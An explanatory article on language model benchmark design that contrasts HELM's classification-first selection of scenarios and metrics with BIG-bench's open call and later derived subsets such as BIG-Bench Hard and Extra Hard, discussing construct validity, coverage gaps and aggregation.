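# HELM's top-down evaluation design compared with bottom-up benchmark collections

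## What a language model benchmark is and how the two designs arose

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare many such models. Two benchmarks from 2022 have come to represent two ways of building one. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, is called top-down because its makers first wrote a classification of what one might want to test, then chose tests to fit it. BIG-bench is called bottom-up because it began with an open call for researchers to submit tasks.

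*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark more fully, as one or more datasets plus a metric (a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number) that together represent some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as its common basis for comparison. Most of the difficulty lies in construct validity, which is how far a score reflects the ability people say it measures. A benchmark can be large, popular and carefully run and still have low construct validity.

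### One question, from dataset to score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, explains its terms with a question from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The question, from the anatomy section, asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and the correct answer, homeostasis. The question, its options and the label marking the correct one make up one instance. A scenario represents one use of a language model. It is defined by a task, a kind of text and a language, and in practice it is a list of instances. Testers use some of these as training examples and the rest to test the model.

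The model receives only a prompt, a single piece of text. HELM's prompt for this question opens with a line that introduces multiple-choice questions and answers about anatomy. It then gives a solved question about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, with lettered options and the answer C. The homeostasis question follows in the same layout, and the prompt ends where its answer should go. The solved question is a few-shot example, which shows the model the form of the task without changing the model's internal settings. HELM normally supplies five such examples. The text the model adds after the prompt is the completion. HELM limits the completion to one token (a word or a piece of a word) for this question, so the correct completion is just the letter D.

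This procedure, which turns a general model into one that answers a given test, is called adaptation. A tester can show the model all four options and ask for a letter, or attach each option to the question separately and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Both methods are common, and they can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

The simplest metric for such a test is exact match, the fraction of questions for which the completion equals the correct answer. Liang and colleagues give illustrative scores for a run on the anatomy questions. Exact match is 0.571, so the model gets about 57% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. The score drops to 0.551 when the testers make small changes to the input, such as typos, and to 0.524 when they make changes such as a switch of dialect. The calibration error, which is the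 average gap between how probable the model rates its answers and how often it is right, is 0.221. One list of questions can therefore produce several scores, and someone has to decide which to compute.

### From one dataset to hundreds of tasks

Raji and colleagues trace the modern benchmark to the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military research agency, promoted a shared routine for research on speech recognition and machine translation. Everyone worked on the same task with the same public training data, and a neutral referee scored the entries. The routine suited narrow jobs because one could check whether the test resembled the job.

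SQuAD, a reading test, still used one task and one dataset and gave each system one score. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text from the article. Their best system scored 51.0% on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 86.8% for people.

Then researchers began to train a model once on a large amount of text and adapt it to many tasks, and a single dataset could no longer measure how general the model was. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine English tasks built on existing public data and averaged the scores. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the non-expert human score of 87.1. The paper introduced a replacement, also called SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks and again a single average. It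 weighted every task equally and said this was because it lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently.

Before GPT-3, testers mostly fine-tuned a model for each task, which meant further training on thousands of labelled examples. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), showed that a large enough model could often do a task with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt (few-shot), one example (one-shot), or an instruction alone (zero-shot). Adding a test now took only a new prompt instead of a training run, so a team could run dozens. Brown and colleagues combined 42 accuracy tests in one chart, but warned readers not to treat it as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". That warning seems right, since they had assembled the tests for a paper about one model.

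Others turned the large suite into a permanent resource. The research group EleutherAI wrote an evaluation harness, software that runs many benchmarks on many models through one interface. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describe it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* as deliberately "non-opinionated" about what to evaluate, though they do have opinions on how to run each test and supply default settings for it. BIG-bench grew through calls for new material. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 tasks in its repository.

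### What HELM's authors found lacking

Doubts about this kind of breadth predate HELM. Raji and colleagues examined GLUE, SuperGLUE and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, and argued that a real test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from some theory of that ability. These benchmarks seemed to them to be "samples of convenience", built from whatever the makers had within reach. They compared the result to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly holds everything in the world and has a room for carrots. They concluded that no dataset can represent general ability. HELM cites their work but takes a milder position, which is to test broadly and state what is missing.

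In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee first complained that existing suites such as SuperGLUE, the EleutherAI harness and BIG-bench "enumerate" their scenarios and metrics. A bare list doesn't show readers what its makers left out. They also objected to the common practice of scoring each task on one main metric, usually accuracy, and measuring concerns such as toxic language on separate datasets. These scores show how often a model answers questions correctly and how often it turns toxic on prompts chosen to provoke it, but not how toxic it is while answering the questions.

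Liang and colleagues' remaining complaint was that nobody could compare the models. They counted 405 datasets across the major papers on language models, and developers had picked from them very unevenly. Google's T5 and a model from the AI company Anthropic, both prominent at the time, had no datasets in common in their original papers. Several commercial models had no public results. Even when two teams had used the same test, one might have fine-tuned its model for it while the other only prompted its model.

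HELM summarizes this unevenness in an often-repeated figure: before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and afterwards on 96.0%. The core scenarios are the 16 on which HELM's team measured all its metrics where it could. These percentages depend on the team's choice of scenarios, and nobody had previously run any of these models on several of them. The case of T5 and the Anthropic model does not depend on that choice, so it is probably better evidence.

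### HELM's three principles

Each complaint has its counterpart in what Liang and colleagues require of a "holistic" evaluation.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, calls for broad coverage and an acknowledgement of what is missing. It first classifies the possible uses of a language model and the qualities one might want from it, then implements part of that classification, so that readers can see what was left out. In the first version, the gaps included every language other than English and newer uses such as writing advertising copy.

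HELM aims to measure seven metrics on each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its 16 core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 combinations, of which the team measured 98. As Liang and colleagues describe it, SQuAD gives a model a single score, GLUE gives it a row of scores, one per task, and HELM gives it a table with scenarios along one side and metrics along the other.

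Liang and colleagues also wanted HELM to test models under standard conditions. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same scenarios, as far as access and technical problems allowed, with the same prompts and the same number of examples. They wanted to judge the language model itself, and a prompt tuned to suit one model would mix the tuner's skill into the result. They concede that a model may do poorly with these prompts and well with others. Identical conditions make the scores comparable, but they may not be fair to each model.

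### Where the two labels come from

The HELM paper calls its method top-down, by which Liang and colleagues mean stating what you want to evaluate before choosing what to include. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) pairs the term with "bottom-up". Anthropic had experience of both designs as a developer, having tried to run BIG-bench on its own models and given HELM's team access to them. It called BIG-bench bottom-up because anyone could submit any task, with limited vetting by expert organisers; by its count, BIG-bench had 204 evaluations from over 450 authors. It called HELM top-down because experts decide which tasks to use.

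Anthropic's distinction concerns who chooses the tests, while the HELM paper's concerns whether a statement of aims comes before the choice. A small panel of experts could pick its favourite datasets without any classification, and an open call could invite tasks to fill the empty cells of a published classification. Liang and colleagues also draw the contrast more widely than Anthropic did, setting their method against collections of datasets in general, with SuperGLUE and the EleutherAI harness as examples alongside BIG-bench. To allow for this wider contrast, a top-down design can be defined as a benchmark whose makers first state what they want to measure and then choose tests to fit. A bottom-up collection is one that people assemble from tasks many contributors propose or from existing datasets.

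Discussions of benchmarks often confuse contributing tasks with collecting datasets. Contributing a task means proposing something to test, as BIG-bench's contributors did, and it gives the contributor a say in what the benchmark covers. Collecting datasets means gathering tests that other people have already published. *Catwalk* (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) presents software that connects models to over 800 existing datasets, counting the parts of larger collections. HELM's team also collected datasets, although some of its targeted tests were new. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes HELM as an aggregation of existing datasets under one protocol.

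Readers can tell very little about which of the two designs a benchmark follows from the fact that its questions were crowdsourced. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write thousands of questions about paragraphs and mark the answers in the text. The researchers had already chosen the articles, the format and the purpose, so the crowdworkers had no part in the design. Crowd-written questions also appear in top-down benchmarks such as HELM, whose core scenarios include OpenBookQA, a science test made up of them.

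### A difference of degree

SuperGLUE shows how the two designs can overlap, since its call for tasks was as open as a bottom-up collection's but its organisers made nearly all the decisions. Three years before HELM and BIG-bench, Wang and colleagues publicly called for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, then tested a standard model and people on the remaining tasks. Six of the final eight tasks came from the call, and the other two came from GLUE.

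The contrast can be divided into three choices, each of which can go either way: who selects the tests, who sets the metric, and who fixes the testing conditions. Liu and colleagues divide benchmark design similarly, using a framework borrowed from the design of school examinations. They distinguish the capability a benchmark is meant to measure, the pool of test items, the way testers present the items to a model, the choice of items actually used, and the rule for turning responses into scores. A decision about one of these does not determine the others.

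The EleutherAI harness leaves selection to its users and supplies default conditions that they can change. HELM's team made all three choices itself for the published results, but it also released its code and invited outsiders to add scenarios, metrics and models. That code can run every BIG-bench task and add metrics beyond accuracy.

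## Top-down selection: how HELM chose its scenarios

Liang and colleagues chose HELM's scenarios from the space of possible tasks, domains (kinds of text) and languages. They wanted to cover as much of this space as possible, keep the number of scenarios small, favour tasks that users meet directly in a product, and stay within their own time and computing budget. These aims conflict, most obviously broad coverage and a small set, so the team had to use its judgement at nearly every step.

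### Building the classification

Liang and colleagues found it difficult to derive a list of tasks for HELM from first principles, so they started with the subject tracks of a major conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The conference covers natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They took 22 tracks from the 2022 conference and wrote down the usual tasks for each. For the track on sentiment and argument, for example, they listed six tasks, including sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and text simplification, but they listed none for five other tracks, including "NLP Applications". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of "canonical" tasks was partly subjective. They also treat all question answering as one task, though specialists would divide it further.

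They had no similar list of domains to borrow, so they described a domain by three properties:

- **What:** the genre, such as news, fiction or scientific papers.
- **When:** the period in which someone wrote the text.
- **Who:** the people who wrote the text, or the people it is about.

HELM leaves out where a text comes from and whether its author typed, handwrote or spoke it, although it says both might matter. It also gives each dataset a single domain, based on the text the model receives, even though the expected answer may be a different kind of text.

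HELM's team barely classified languages. The world has over 6,000, and many have almost no test data. Fula, a West African language, has more than 65 million speakers but few if any NLP datasets. Most of the models the team planned to test worked only in English, so the team turned to varieties of English instead, such as African American English and the English spoken in Kenya or Singapore.

### From 22 tracks to 16 core scenarios

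Liang and colleagues first removed tasks they thought unsuitable for a text-only English model, such as image captioning and translation. Next they removed tasks they judged not to be user-facing, including parsing (working out a sentence's grammar) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places), which have traditionally been intermediate steps inside larger programs. They also dropped natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) because few products do this for its own sake. They left dialogue to a companion study.

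Five tasks remained: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. The team added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many small classification tasks that no track covers. It then picked existing datasets for each task.

| Task | Core scenarios | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without the source text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU, BoolQ | A spread of texts (web searches, stories, conversations) and of skills (common sense, specialist knowledge) |
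| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) | The largest public collection of judgements about which passages answer a query |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | The best-studied datasets on whether summaries stay true to the article |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Comes with altered reviews for testing robustness |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Labels the social groups that each comment mentions |
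| Miscellaneous text classification | RAFT | Eleven sorting tasks with real applications |

Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering, so in a plain average over scenarios, question answering counts for more than the other five tasks combined. Liang and colleagues say that "core" doesn't mean these scenarios are more fundamental than the rest.

The classification determined which tasks appear in the table, but it had much less influence on the choice of datasets. The team had the engineering time for only one sentiment dataset, and it chose IMDB's film reviews because they already had a contrast set, a set of reviews altered to reverse the correct answer, which could be used to measure robustness. It chose BoolQ partly for the same reason. A bank that wants to sort complaints by mood will therefore find only film reviews under sentiment analysis, although the classification gives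 no reason to prefer them to complaints.

### The seven targeted evaluations

The core scenarios measure how useful a model is but reveal little about the abilities behind its scores. Liang and colleagues therefore added seven targeted evaluations with 26 more scenarios, which brought the total to 42. Three test abilities (command of English, knowledge and reasoning), and four test risks (reproducing copyrighted text, writing disinformation, social bias and toxic language). The team chose abilities it regarded as basic components of language use and took the risks from other researchers' published classifications of harm.

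HELM is most clearly top-down where the team wrote a new test because no existing one suited its purpose. To measure knowledge of single facts, the team considered an earlier dataset called LAMA, but wanted more variety than its 40 or so general types of fact, such as a person's place of birth. It built WikiFact instead, naming 12 subject areas, including law, economics and biomedicine, and choosing 86 types of fact from Wikidata, a public database. For each type, it sampled 1,000 facts and wrote a sentence for the model to finish, similar to "The capital of France is". The team also built LegalSupport, which gives a model a legal argument and the conclusions of two court cases and asks which case better supports the argument.

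The disinformation test repeats HELM's general procedure on a small scale. An existing classification named six ways language models could help a disinformation campaign, and the team tested two of them: writing headlines that support a given claim, and writing posts that set social groups against each other. The team chose these two because they were closest to what disinformation researchers worry about, and because they need only short outputs, which take little compute to produce in large numbers.

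HELM also covers varieties of English. One scenario uses texts from ten countries, and another compares tweets associated with African American and White users. Both measure only how well a model predicts the text, because this needs no labelled answers. They can show that a model predicts Jamaican English less accurately than American English, but not whether it answers a Jamaican user's questions less accurately.

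### An example: questions about doctors' notes

Liang and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an example in which the task is question answering, the "what" is clinical notes, the "who" is the doctors who write them, the "when" is now and the language is English. A hospital might want a model that does this to read a patient's notes and report which drugs caused a reaction.

Question answering on clinical notes passes every filter because question answering is on the task list, it is user-facing, and a text-only English model can attempt it. Yet no HELM scenario from 2022 matches it, apparently because the team went through tasks one by one but not domains. It considered domains only while choosing datasets, and for question answering it settled on web searches, stories and conversations. Its aim of keeping the set small was then a reason not to add more. The rules allow a clinical scenario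 but don't require one. The closest match in the core set is probably the medical part of MMLU, such as the anatomy questions, but those are exam questions rather than notes.

Later versions of HELM have come closer to what the hospital needs. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes HELM Lite, a smaller version with ten scenarios, including medicine, law and translation. The medical scenario is MedQA. In a file of scenario labels for HELM, Stanford NLP gives MedQA's "what" as US medical licensing exams and its "who" as "problem setters". MedQA therefore matches the hospital's task and language, but not its text or the people who wrote it. The documentation by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that built HELM, also includes a scenario in which a model reads a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the clinical note. The note is the right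 kind of text, but the model has to write it instead of answering questions about it. The classification lets the hospital name exactly how each test differs from its own need.

### What HELM's authors list as missing

Liang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to what the first version lacks. Its main entries on scenarios are:

- **Tasks:** writing advertising copy, stories and emails, which companies were already selling as products, and data-to-text generation, which turns tables or records into prose.
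- **What:** biomedical and clinical, financial, educational and customer-service text. They count legal text as only partly covered.
- **When:** very recent text, which models with fixed training data may handle badly, and historical text.
- **Who:** groups defined by age or by social and economic status, non-native speakers of English, and divisions that matter outside the US, such as caste in India.
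- **Languages:** everything other than English.

The HELM paper lists topics missing from its targeted evaluations: planning, spam and fraud, leaks of personal information, and harms such as condescending or dehumanising language. It also lists missing metrics, models and ways of prompting.

HELM's list of acknowledged gaps limits what readers can infer from a good score. Without it, they may assume that a model that ranks first on many tests is good at everything. A hospital can see from the list that HELM's 2022 results are almost no evidence of how well a model handles clinical notes, however high it ranks.

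The reason for a gap also affects how it can be filled. HELM's team left translation out because it was testing English models, and parsing because it wasn't user-facing. HELM has almost no text by elderly speakers because hardly any datasets exist. A developer can add translation by choosing an existing dataset, as HELM Lite later did, but someone would have to collect new text by elderly speakers.

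Liang and colleagues listed data-to-text generation beside ACL's "Generation" track in their table of tasks. The task has users, but they left it out of the final six tasks in the core set, and they call the omission an oversight. Because they wrote their classification down, readers can find the omission by comparing the table with the final six.

The list of gaps is less reliable for domains. HELM includes some biomedical, financial and customer-service text, although Liang and colleagues write that it has none. In RAFT, models sort bank customers' queries and spot reports of harmful drug effects, and one of the English tests includes biomedical papers. The error is harmless because it understates HELM's coverage, but it suggests that the authors compiled this part of the list from memory and judgement. They had no full list of domains, so they could hardly have found the gaps by subtracting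 the domains HELM covers.

### How top-down is the procedure?

HELM selects its scenarios from a classification, but in practice the selection depends a good deal on what was already available.

The clearest case is the task list, which HELM took from the tracks of the ACL conference. A conference's tracks reflect what researchers submit papers about, which depends on their training, the available data and what reviewers accept. ACL's 2022 *Call for Papers* describes the relevant topics as including, but "not limited to", those it names. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks aren't the only ones, or even those with the greatest social or economic impact. Raji and colleagues had criticised earlier benchmarks as samples of convenience, and one could make a milder version of that complaint about HELM, which borrowed a convenient list of tasks instead of a convenient set of datasets.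 The list is still an improvement because it is public, ACL drew it up for another purpose, and it includes many tasks that HELM's team had to give reasons for leaving out.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can list uses that don't exist yet. Liang and colleagues noticed that people were already using commercial models for jobs that no ACL track mentioned, such as writing advertising copy. They found this gap by looking at what start-ups were selling. Their own table of tasks would never have revealed it, because a classification can only show gaps in the categories it already has. They conclude that we can't conceive of the full range of tasks until we see the technology that makes us think of them. The classification therefore needs regular revision from outside. The team accepts this and calls HELM a "living benchmark".

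The choice of datasets limits the design further. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* objects that HELM neither generates new test questions nor systematically covers the abilities within each domain. HELM did generate new questions for WikiFact and LegalSupport, but the objection holds for the core scenarios. For instance, both summarisation datasets consist of news articles, and Liang and colleagues themselves suggest adding fields where people need summaries more.

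Some of the labels also look like later additions to existing datasets. In the later file from Stanford NLP, the "who" for MMLU is "various online sources", which doesn't identify the writers. The "when" for NarrativeQA is 2018, the year of the paper that introduced it, although "when" is supposed to mean the time of writing and the passages come from books and film scripts. If the team had chosen these datasets to fill particular slots for author and period, it could probably have named those slots more precisely.

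### Covering each feature separately

HELM's team would ideally have tested every combination of task and domain, but settled for covering tasks, domains and languages separately. If there were six tasks, five genres and ten varieties of English, for example, testing every combination would take 300 scenarios, but ten well-chosen scenarios would be enough to include each task, genre and variety at least once.

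Liang and colleagues give practical reasons for this choice: many combinations have no dataset, each scenario takes effort to implement, and every test uses computing time. They add that more results can make a benchmark harder to understand. These are good reasons, and a benchmark with 300 scenarios might never have been published.

The drawback is that a model can do well on a task and on a kind of text separately, but badly when the two are combined. Liang and colleagues give the example of detecting toxic language in text by members of marginalised groups. A model might mistake ordinary features of a dialect for abuse. CivilComments doesn't test this, because its labels show which groups a comment mentions, not who wrote it. HELM's fairness metric helps a little by rewriting some test questions in African American English, but automatic substitutions are a weak replacement for what people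 actually write. The clinical example is a similar gap. HELM covers question answering and has some medical text elsewhere, but it has no question-answering scenario about doctors' notes.

### Whose priorities the selection reflects

If testing everything is impossible, someone has to decide what matters most. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) use the history of IQ testing to argue that this decision always rests on ethical values. They point out that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call someone intelligent, we report what they can do and praise them for it. Benchmarks similarly describe how an AI system behaves and rank it as better or worse.

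Like Raji and colleagues, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that no single task can stand for general ability. The number of possible tasks is enormous, perhaps infinite, so researchers must choose among them. They add that a popular benchmark encourages developers to improve whatever it tests, so choosing tasks means choosing which abilities to encourage, which requires some view of which abilities are worth having. They contrast SuperGLUE, whose makers presented it as a measure of progress towards general language understanding, with HELM, which includes toxicity detection and whose makers openly describe their selection as a matter of values. They clearly prefer HELM's approach.

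HELM's team relied on its own judgement of which tasks were "user-facing", and by its own account got data-to-text generation wrong. Researchers could find out which tasks people use, but even perfect usage figures wouldn't settle whether a tool that thousands of people use to write adverts deserves a test more than one that a hundred doctors use to check prescriptions.

The argument applies to every benchmark, so it can't show that experts choose better than an open call would. An open call also reflects values, those of whoever responds to it. HELM's method has the advantage that its makers state their priorities, so critics can dispute them. For example, anyone who thinks natural language inference should have been included can find the rule that excluded it and argue against that rule.

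Stating priorities doesn't make them representative, though. Liang and colleagues also ranked their scenarios from 1 to 4 in importance so they could drop the least important when money ran short, and they call these rankings subjective. They note that influential benchmarks tend to come from wealthy and powerful institutions, including Stanford. In their launch post, written after the Stanford team had chosen all 42 scenarios, Bommasani and colleagues say that benchmarks should be "democratic" and ask the wider community to point out gaps and help set priorities.

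## Bottom-up collection: how BIG-bench gathered its tasks

BIG-bench's organisers invited anyone to submit a task, and the benchmark consists of the submissions they accepted. HELM's team instead chose its scenarios first and then asked the wider community what it had missed. BIG-bench is short for "Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark". The imitation game was Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence.

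Researchers at 132 institutions contributed the 204 tasks, according to Synced's news report from the month of the launch, *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes that the contributors came from Google, OpenAI and the wider AI and software communities.

The organisers had no classification, but they did have an aim. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they thought that benchmarks such as SuperGLUE tested narrow skills, while models trained on huge amounts of web text were showing unexpected abilities, such as simple arithmetic. They wanted to follow such abilities as models grew, so three of their ten criteria were that a task should make sense to people, be too hard for current models and be impossible to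 solve by memorising the internet.

### What people sent

Some BIG-bench tasks are odd. In one, the model reads a chess position as text and has to find the single move that wins. In others, it has to guess a film title from a row of emojis, play a part in a mock trial, spot sarcasm, or name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) mentions linguistics, childhood development, biology and software development among the subjects.

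The organisers also gave the tasks to a team of people, who could search the web. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model of 2022 scored about 76%, the average person about 61% and the best person 100%. Guessing would score 25%. No model at that time beat the best person on any task.

Contributions could be small. Researchers who later worked with the collection had to remove tasks with fewer than about 100 questions. The low threshold matters for specialists. A doctor with a free weekend could write 40 questions about invented clinical notes and the drug reactions they record, the test that the hospital in the earlier example couldn't find in HELM. She wouldn't need a labelling budget, or a committee to put clinical notes on a list first.

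### How closely the organisers checked

The organisers evidently did review submissions, but incomplete or faulty tasks still got through. Anthropic called the vetting limited, and its engineers found bugs in some of the tasks when they tried to run them. Kearns writes that relevant experts evaluated every task, both to check its construction and to provide a human score for comparison. That can't be quite right, because the researchers who later made a smaller version of BIG-bench excluded tasks that had no human score.

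Some later open calls have been much more selective. Reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submissions for *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, and 56 of 182 for *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test built from physicists' own research problems.

### Gathering tests that already exist

EleutherAI's evaluation harness is also bottom-up, but it collects published tests instead of inviting new ones as BIG-bench did. Biderman and colleagues call it an "orchestration library".

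They built it because running even a well-known test correctly is harder than it looks. Nearly every question in ARC, a school science test, has four options, but one has five. HumanEval, a programming test, provides example tests for all but three of its problems. A team that writes its own code for dozens of benchmarks will miss some of these details, and its scores will differ from everyone else's for no good reason.

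The harness's developers choose default settings for a test by first looking for a procedure that the companies and groups training models agree on. If there is none, they use the benchmark's official code if it is unambiguous, then whatever model evaluators agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They give trainers priority partly because trainers are hard to persuade and many don't let outsiders test their models, so everyone else has to copy their methods to get comparable numbers. Biderman and colleagues say that naming a harness task and software version has become a "de facto" standard for reporting results.

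The harness's best-known use was in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face. Kearns reports that the leaderboard's second version had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025, all produced with a modified copy of the harness. He thinks it is almost certainly the largest public collection of such results.

The harness leaves the choice of tests to its users, so the leaderboard's organisers had to make their own selection, and they chose six tests for the second version. For many open-source developers, the leaderboard defined what counted as a good model. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers tuned their models to the exact layout of the leaderboard's prompts, down to the separators between parts of the text, instead of improving the abilities behind the scores.

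### The case for an open call

HELM's team found its tasks in ACL's conference tracks, which probably wouldn't have led anyone to emoji film titles or mock trials. The best argument for an open call is that a large group of people with different training will think of tasks that a small group won't, and the organisers don't have to know in advance what those tasks are.

The argument for bottom-up collection is strongest for the purpose BIG-bench's organisers had in mind, which was to discover unexpected abilities in models. A list of expected uses is a poor place to start that search. It is better to have several hundred people each test something strange that they happen to know about. Many of these tests will be uninformative, but that is acceptable if some reveal abilities nobody was looking for.

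A bottom-up collection is also easier to expand. HELM's team has to decide where a new scenario belongs and what it adds, while a collection can accept another task without making those decisions, so one contributor is enough to bring in a new field.

### The case against

The tasks vary in quality, and readers can't always tell from the scores alone which ones are bad. When Ye and colleagues prepared BIG-bench's published results for analysis, they kept 134 tasks. Among the tasks they removed were those on which every model had scored zero. Such a task may be very hard or may have a faulty answer key, and someone has to inspect it to find out which.

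BIG-bench also doesn't list what it leaves out. A subject may be missing because nobody thought of it, because somebody did but had no time to write a task, or because the organisers turned the task down. HELM lists its gaps, but a reader of BIG-bench has to go through some 200 tasks to find a gap, and still won't know why the subject is missing.

In a plain average over tasks, a subject's weight depends on how many tasks people submitted about it. Counting subtasks separately makes the weights more uneven. Ye and colleagues kept 134 tasks containing 313 subtasks, and treated the subtasks as separate tasks of equal standing. If a doctor submits one set of questions and a linguist divides a similar set into ten subtasks, the linguist's work counts ten times as much. HELM's average is uneven too, favouring question answering, but HELM's own team made that choice and published a classification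 that readers can use to judge it.

Ye and colleagues add that tasks from the research community may not resemble what people use models for. HELM's task list may have the same problem, though its team limited the core set to user-facing tasks. The known criteria for BIG-bench tasks are that they make sense, are difficult and can't be solved by memorisation.

### BIG-Bench Hard: five filters

Few people wanted to run 204 tasks for every new model, so smaller versions soon followed. The organisers themselves offered BIG-bench Lite, though Ye and colleagues could find no account of how they had selected it. Four months after the launch, a team led by Mirac Suzgun released BIG-Bench Hard, which became more popular and has an explicit procedure. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list its filters. Suzgun's team removed:

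1. tasks with more than three subtasks;
2. tasks with fewer than 103 examples;
3. tasks without scores from human raters;
4. tasks that use a metric other than multiple choice or exact match;
5. tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

This left 23 tasks. The team then took up to 250 questions from each, for a total of 6,511.

Only the comparison with human raters selects for difficulty. The other criteria make the test easier to run, score and interpret. These rules are sensible, but they exclude a lot. The questions on Hindu mythology fail because the best model had already beaten the average person, 76% to 61%. The doctor's 40 questions would be too few, however useful they were. A mock trial has no single correct answer, so it would presumably fail on the metric. None of these is among the 23 tasks, and neither are the chess and emoji tasks. The 23 cover a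 much narrower range than the open call produced, and include evaluating logical expressions, working out dates, keeping track of objects that people swap, and recommending films. Schaeffer and colleagues sort most of them into traditional language tasks and more algorithmic ones.

Ye and colleagues measured how well BIG-Bench Hard represents the full collection. They trained a program to predict a model's score on a task from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. They then imagined that a developer had tested a new family of models on only a small subset of tasks, and judged the subset by how accurately the program predicted the family's scores on all the others.

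Ye and colleagues found that BIG-Bench Hard predicted models' results across BIG-bench less accurately than random sets of the same number of tasks. They counted 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and random sets of 16 worked about as well. So did a set of eight, the best of 5,000 they drew at random. In one case, predictions from BIG-Bench Hard ranked a small Google model above a version of GPT-3 that had better results across BIG-bench. Subsets also did well when the researchers grouped similar tasks and took one from each group, which suggests that variety makes a small set informative.

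Suzgun's team did not intend BIG-Bench Hard to represent all of BIG-bench, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and hard tasks are a sensible choice for studying the limits of model ability. But people who read a BIG-Bench Hard score as a summary of BIG-bench miss the variety that was the main reason for the open call.

It isn't clear that the 23 tasks measure reasoning, as people usually say they do. Models did much better on them when the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning written out. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the reasoning in those examples with nonsense but kept the correct final answers. One of their examples simplifies a logical expression on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, did almost as well with the nonsense as with valid reasoning, and better than with no reasoning. They tested only one model, but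 the result is a reason not to treat higher scores on these tasks as evidence of better logic.

Researchers preparing the experiment found logical errors in the original worked examples by Suzgun's team for at least three tasks. In one arithmetic example, −41 becomes −61 halfway through, yet the final answer is correct. Suzgun's team confirmed the errors. Evidently, central selection by a few experts doesn't guarantee careful checking either.

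### BIG-Bench Extra Hard: the same skills with harder questions

By early 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, so those tasks could no longer separate them, a problem known as saturation. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which had used BIG-Bench Hard as one of its six tests, closed at about the same time. Kearns reports that its organisers considered it obsolete because models had become better at reasoning and at acting as agents, which the six tests didn't assess.

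BIG-Bench Extra Hard appeared in 2025 as a replacement for BIG-Bench Hard, which it criticised for saturation, short inputs and high chance scores. Kearns lists the answer options for the 19 tasks he analysed in the leaderboard's multiple-choice version. Eight have only two options, so guessing would get about half of their questions right. Averaged over all 19 tasks, guessing would score roughly 30%.

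The makers replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) lists many-step deduction, keeping track of objects and times over long texts, and learning new rules from examples among the new tasks. Each task has 200 questions, except for one with 120, for a total of 4,520.

The headline score also changed, to a slightly adjusted harmonic mean over the tasks. For *n* task scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the ordinary harmonic mean is *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ), and low scores pull it down sharply. A model with 80% on one task and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of about 9.4%. This measure rewards models that are competent at everything and makes weak models look very weak. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model trained specially for reasoning scored 44.8%.

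### Where scores stood in 2026

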